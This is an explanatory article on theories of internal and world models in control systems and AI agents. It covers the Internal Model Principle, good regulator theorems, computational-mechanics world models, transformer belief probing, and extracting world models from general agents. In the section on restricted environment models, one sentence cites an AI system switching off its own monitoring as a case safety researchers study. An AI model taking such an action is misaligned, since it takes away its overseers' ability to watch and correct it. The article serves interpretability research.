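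To see why, suppose each push now adds to the plant's previous position, and the plant also receives a random nudge of 0.1 to one side or the other at every step. The target is now anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. A controller that only flips will still cancel the environment's pushes, but the nudges accumulate. Eventually there will have been six more nudges to one side than to the other, and the plant will leave the target. To prevent this, the controller needs some finer pushes, and it has to use them while the plant is still on target. Its next state then depends on p as well as c, so Assumption 3 fails even though the controller always keeps the plant on target.

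Assumption 3 is probably the "HUGE assumption" that Baltieri mentioned in Tokyo. He said that restating the IMP in his own terms had helped him find an assumption that made him "question the whole framework". In brackets he wrote "it's open loop?" and said he hoped it could be fixed. He didn't explain further, but the remark fits Assumption 3 and none of the other three.

One repair is to treat small errors as zero. In *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, a research fellow who wanted to use the IMP to study agents considers this but doubts it would always work, because in some systems small errors grow into large ones. The repair also leaves out any system that keeps updating its internal state from observations, as a driver does who watches the road while already in the correct lane. Most systems that alignment researchers worry about probably keep updating in this way.

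### From a model to a belief

In Oxford, Baltieri described a route from the IMP to Bayesian inference as work in progress. The 2025 paper completes it, using beliefs that are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Once the two-state controller has settled, it is in state c = 0 only when e is 0 or 2, so one can interpret that state as the belief "e is 0 or 2" and c = 1 as the belief "e is 1 or 3". Someone who believed "e is 0 or 2" and knew the environment's rule would next believe "e is 1 or 3". The controller's flip from c = 0 to c = 1 matches this update.

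An interpretation map requires this kind of match between physical changes and Bayesian updating. Theorem IV.5 shows that every model in the IMP's sense produces an interpretation map if neither system has inputs. Running the model's map backwards gives an interpretation in which each state of the model stands for the set of all states that map to it.

One of the resulting reasoner's two odd limitations is that it ignores its observations. The interpretation uses a blurred version of the environment's rule, in which state 0 leads to "1 or 3" instead of to 1, because the controller has only one state for both 1 and 3. A reasoner using this rule would expect "1 or 3" next whether it had just seen that e was exactly 0 or exactly 2. Its beliefs still change over time and track the environment, even though evidence never affects them.

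The reasoner's beliefs also never overlap, because each environment state maps to one controller state and so can appear in only one belief. This kind of model therefore cannot describe a detective who first suspects the butler or the cook, and later the cook or the gardener. It also cannot describe the Bayesian interpretation of the thermostat, in which both beliefs leave some chance of a cold room and of a warm one, and the switch responds to every reading. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the IMP's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, and that interpretation maps offer a more general one.

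### Where is the model?

Baltieri and colleagues emphasise that their internal models are maps between systems, drawn by a designer or control theorist who describes both from outside, and not components that an engineer could find by taking the controller apart. The two-state controller contains only a switch. Nothing in it calculates e mod 2, and the same switch would equally well model a lamp that blinked at the right rate. Baltieri and colleagues infer from the map that someone must have designed the controller to predict, in some way, how the whole system works.

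Thobani objects that maps of this kind are too easy to find. He considers a version of the IMP with the extra condition that one can work out the environment's starting state by watching the controller for long enough. (The two-state controller meets this condition only if states 0 and 2 count as the same state, and likewise 1 and 3.) He then describes a radioactive rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach for good, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock's radioactivity works as a clock. From the time and the rock's position, one can tell whether the present wave is high or low, so the rock satisfies the formal criteria for a model of the waves.

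Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that something uses to guide its behaviour. The two-state controller comes closer to this than the rock, because its state determines the push that cancels the disturbance. It would also stay in step with the disturbance for a while if someone cut its connection to the plant and fed it a constant zero. Thobani's other example, a bicycle's suspension spring, could not do this, since its length reflects the height of the ground only while the ground presses on it.

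*Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* adds that the correspondence need not be causal. Two accurate clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton model each other in the IMP's sense, but hitting one with a hammer has no effect on the other. This supports Baltieri's earlier criticism that his own approach lacks any account of causality. The post also criticises the IMP for covering only the states in which the controller has already succeeded. In the example, that leaves out steps 0 to 2, when the controller makes a mistake and corrects it, which is the part that looks most like pursuing a goal.

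### A good regulator theorem that includes doorstops

Virgo and colleagues, who include Baltieri, avoid the open-loop assumption by starting from interpretation maps. In their set-up, an agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes accordingly. An observer chooses a "good set" G of combined states of agent and environment. G could be all the states in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C, or all those in which an animal's temperature is healthy. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the system never leaves once inside.

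For each agent state x, one can collect the environment states that R pairs with it:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

Virgo and colleagues interpret this set as what the agent believes when it is in state x. Since the system never leaves R, the environment's next state always belongs to the belief that goes with the agent's next state. The beliefs therefore change like those of a careful reasoner who may forget details. Since R lies inside G, the agent always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when one can interpret it this way. For the two-state controller, R contains the four combinations that recur after step 3, and the beliefs are again "0 or 2" and "1 or 3", now with the plant at 0.

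The theorem needs neither Assumption 3 nor Assumption 4. The agent can keep responding to its sensors, may see only part of its environment, and doesn't have to succeed from every starting point. Its beliefs can also overlap. The proof covers only deterministic systems. Virgo and colleagues expect that it would extend easily to sets of possible outcomes, which would include the nudges in the noisy example, but they are less sure about extending it to probabilities.

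The theorem is so general because its definition of a model requires very little. The paper itself describes the beliefs as the set R "in disguise", so the result comes close to restating, in terms of beliefs, that the agent succeeds. The observer also has to decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set R to use, so another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

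One way to reduce this freedom is to let the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists, much as Beer does for animals. Baltieri ended his Oxford talk with viability theory, the mathematics for this. It studies systems that must stay within a region when one knows what could happen next but not how likely it is. He called it "rather niche", but useful for identifying which systems meet the criteria for having an internal model.

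Even with a fixed goal, some models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator, so by the theorem it has a model. But it has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs depend on the evidence. They expect many systems to fall between the two, but do not yet have a way to measure where.

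Conant and Ashby concluded that designing a regulator should begin with building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice because designing a regulator as simple as a doorstop doesn't require a model. An AI system's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that it has a meaningful model. Researchers would also have to show that the system's internal states change with what it observes, and that its actions depend on those changes.

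## What do these results say about world models and goals in AI systems?

An AI system that does a task well may have learned to predict its surroundings, its own behaviour, or only how the two usually unfold together. In their 2026 paper on world models, Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers should decide which of these they are looking for before asking whether a network has a world model.

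### Three kinds of world model

For a coding assistant that runs commands and reads the output, an environment model predicts the output that would follow any sequence of commands. An agent model predicts which commands the assistant would run, given any sequence of outputs. A joint model predicts the whole log of commands and outputs for the sessions that actually occur.

Baltieri and colleagues define all three with computational mechanics, a theory of the simplest machines that can predict a process. They start from histories, which are complete records of past actions and observations, and group together those that lead to the same predictions. Two histories h and h′ share a state of the environment model if

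P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every possible sequence of future actions. The agent model swaps the roles of actions and observations. In the joint model, h and h′ share a state if they give the same probability to every future sequence of actions and observations. Each model keeps everything in the past that helps with its own predictions, and has as few states as that allows.

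Researchers who use these definitions don't have to guess the environment's hidden variables, because the states depend only on actions and observations. But they still have to decide what counts as an action or an observation, because the definitions don't specify the boundary between agent and environment.

### A coin in a box

The paper's main example amounts to a coin in a closed box. An agent can shake the box, which gives a fresh fair toss, or wait, which leaves the coin as it is. After each action, a sensor reports heads or tails. The paper allows any error rate below one half, but here we assume the sensor is right 80% of the time.

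After a shake and one report of heads, the coin shows heads with probability 80%. If the agent then waits and gets a second report of heads, the probability rises to 94.1%, and a third takes it to 98.5%, because each report multiplies the odds by four. The probability that one more wait will bring another report of heads rises from 68% to 76.5% to 79.1%, and approaches 80% without reaching it. An environment model has to cover arbitrarily long runs of waiting, so it needs infinitely many states.

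The agent in the example shakes the box and waits once. If the report after that wait is heads, it waits once more. Then it starts again. The agent model needs only three states, one for each stage of this routine. The joint model needs only five, because the agent never waits more than twice in a row.

| Situation | Probability that the coin shows heads | Next action | Probability that the next report is heads |
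|---|---|---|---|
| Time to shake | does not matter | shake | 0.50 |
| First wait, last report heads | 0.80 | wait | 0.68 |
| First wait, last report tails | 0.20 | wait | 0.32 |
| Second wait, last two reports heads | 0.94 | wait | 0.76 |
| Second wait, reports tails then heads | 0.50 | wait | 0.50 |

### Actions the agent never takes

Baltieri and colleagues then restrict the environment model to actions that the agent might take. Given any other action, it returns an error symbol and stays in an error state from then on. For the coin, the restricted model has six states: the five in the table and the error state.

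Their main result is that the joint model completely determines this restricted environment model. Histories that share a joint state also share a restricted state, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. Its predictions are the joint probability of an action and an observation divided by the probability of the action. The same holds for an agent model restricted to observations that the environment can produce.

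The joint model does not always determine the unrestricted environment model. Suppose a third wait in a row always turned the coin to tails. The agent never waits three times, so its records would look the same whether or not the box followed this rule.

For interpretability, Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's behaviour may describe only the interaction between that agent and its environment. A state inside the coding assistant that perfectly predicts its logs may not predict what would happen after a command the assistant never runs. Safety researchers often ask what would follow from actions a system never takes, such as switching off its own monitoring.

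The restriction is less useful when unusual actions are unlikely rather than impossible. If the agent had even a tiny chance of waiting again each time, arbitrarily long waits would be possible, and both the joint model and the restricted one would need infinitely many states. Language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, so the restriction removes nothing unless the sampling method rules some tokens out. A version that ignored very unlikely actions would probably suit language models better, but the paper covers only exact models.

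### Beliefs inside a transformer

The paper suggests searching trained networks for beliefs about themselves, their interactions and their environment. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tried something related in *Beliefs in feedback*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They connected two simple random machines, each with a hidden memory, so that each one's output was the other's input. They then trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in the combined sequence. An ideal observer who knew the machines' rules would use Bayesian filtering to track both memories. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that this observer can store a separate belief about each machine without losing information, as long as the two memories start out independent.

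The transformers stored the beliefs separately too. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations fitted to predict some quantity, recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about both machines. By training step 50,000, it accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in those beliefs on new data.

A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also replaced the activations that encoded the belief about one machine with those from a different sequence. The network's prediction then moved about 98% of the way to what the ideal observer would predict with the substituted belief. This is good evidence that the network uses the beliefs, although the method did not work for every pair of machines they tried.

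Separate beliefs also take fewer dimensions to represent. In a version of the game of telephone, where each machine passes its message to the next, tracking N machines jointly can take 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 8N. For five machines, that is 59,048 dimensions compared with 40. Ehrlich and colleagues counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's activations. With three to five machines, the count was within one of that expected for separate beliefs. For joint beliefs, it would have been 19, 52 and 124.

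The saving shrank when the team hid one machine's output. The ideal beliefs no longer separated and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks needed 27 on average instead of 16. A language model that receives only one side of an exchange might have the same difficulty.

These results extend *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which studied transformers that predict several processes at once. It found that the transformers tend to split their representations into separate parts early in training, even when this makes their predictions worse. So separate representations of two things may reflect the network's own bias as well as the structure of the world.

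"Beliefs in feedback" proves that any pair of random sequences can be described as the output of two machines responding to each other. Finding such a description therefore can't answer the question Baltieri asks on his Manifund profile, which is what principles lead a system to separate into an agent and an environment. A description that makes the model much smaller is better evidence of a separation, but several may do so, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know which one a transformer would tend to use. They also knew the correct beliefs in advance, which nobody does for a commercial language model. They plan to look next for methods that work without that knowledge.

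### What a general agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They also show how to extract that model from the agent's choices.

The environment in their proof has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

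To see how the extraction works, imagine a lever that opens a door with unknown probability p. The experimenter tells the agent to pull it 20 times and to make one of two outcomes come true: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it is going for. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent goes for "more than r" as long as r is 5 or less, and for "at most r" once r reaches 6. An experimenter who sees the switch can infer that p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full model of the environment, in which the error for each probability p is at most

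√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices.

They tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about success. The extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

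In Baltieri's terms, the extracted model is an unrestricted environment model. It covers actions the agent might never take if left alone, because the experimenter can set goals that require them. If someone could ask the agent with the coin to wait three times and finish on heads, it would need to know about the trick. This agent takes no requests, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also excludes the doorstop, which counts as having a model under the good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

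*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, provided δ is below one half. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, even a perfect agent need not know the underlying world. That case may be more realistic, since AI systems learn from feedback on what a person or machine has observed.

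*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent does not meet the success condition, a false model of the environment can fit its behaviour as well as the true one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which an accurate model was extracted from an agent that had learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four targets. A new policy trained inside the extracted model did nearly as well as possible on all three test tasks, and agents that performed better tended to have better models. The method requires access to the system's internals because it uses the agent's estimates of future reward as well as its choices.

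Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the information in a world model is present in the agent's policy. None of these results shows that an agent plans with its model.

### Where goals come in

The experimenter in that theorem sets the agent's goals and therefore knows them. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a model. Each method needs two of the three to find the third. When a trained system's goals are in doubt, researchers may have only its behaviour. If it keeps pressing the wrong button, it might have the wrong goal or be mistaken about what the button does.

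Baltieri's theories also start with a goal that a designer or observer supplies. In March 2023, he equated having goals with controlling a set of variables. He summed up agents as "systems with models and goals", but his mathematics covered only the models.

Baltieri's last slide that day sketched two ways to add goals. The first treats them as "objects of the 'same kind'" as the rest of the theory and adds another dimension to his diagrams of maps between systems. Presumably a goal would then be its own dynamical system, like a changing temperature schedule that a heating system has to follow. The second treats goals as parameters of the existing systems, like the setting on a thermostat's dial. He added that the agent's presence should somehow change these parameters, perhaps because a dial that only the owner can turn represents the owner's goal. Neither sketch includes a way to identify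 a given system's goal.

He returned to the subject in 2024 with a talk called *On the interplay between goals and action-orientedness*, at a workshop on goal-directed behaviour in Bilbao. The talk was about "action-oriented" models, which leave out whatever doesn't matter for what the agent does. Baltieri wanted to define them using bisimulation, an idea from computer science. In its usual form for reinforcement learning, bisimulation groups two states if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities. A robot looking for the exit can then treat a room with red walls and an otherwise identical room with blue walls as one state. Other versions compare only the actions the agent's policy would choose, and the 2026 paper likens its restricted models to these.

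Baltieri presented this as work in progress. He noted that bisimulations are hard to compute exactly, but that deep reinforcement learning already uses approximations. The idea could therefore be tried on real networks sooner than the sketches from 2023. If a network ignores the colour of the walls, its goal probably doesn't depend on colour. But this would only narrow down the possible goals. In the usual form of bisimulation, reversing every reward leaves the groups of states unchanged, so a robot whose goal is to reach the exit groups them in the same way as one whose goal is to stay away from it.

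The agent model from the 2026 paper does not fill the gap. It can predict everything the agent with the coin will do, but its three states don't indicate what the shaking and waiting are for. Baltieri and colleagues mention that one could weight future observations by how desirable they are, which would connect their models to active inference, but someone would still have to supply the weights.

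A more promising way to find a system's goal is to change its circumstances. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully identify a goal only from the best policies for several different environments. Researchers could rewire the button, make sure the system knows, and see whether it still presses the button. This is close to the causal test for agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed.
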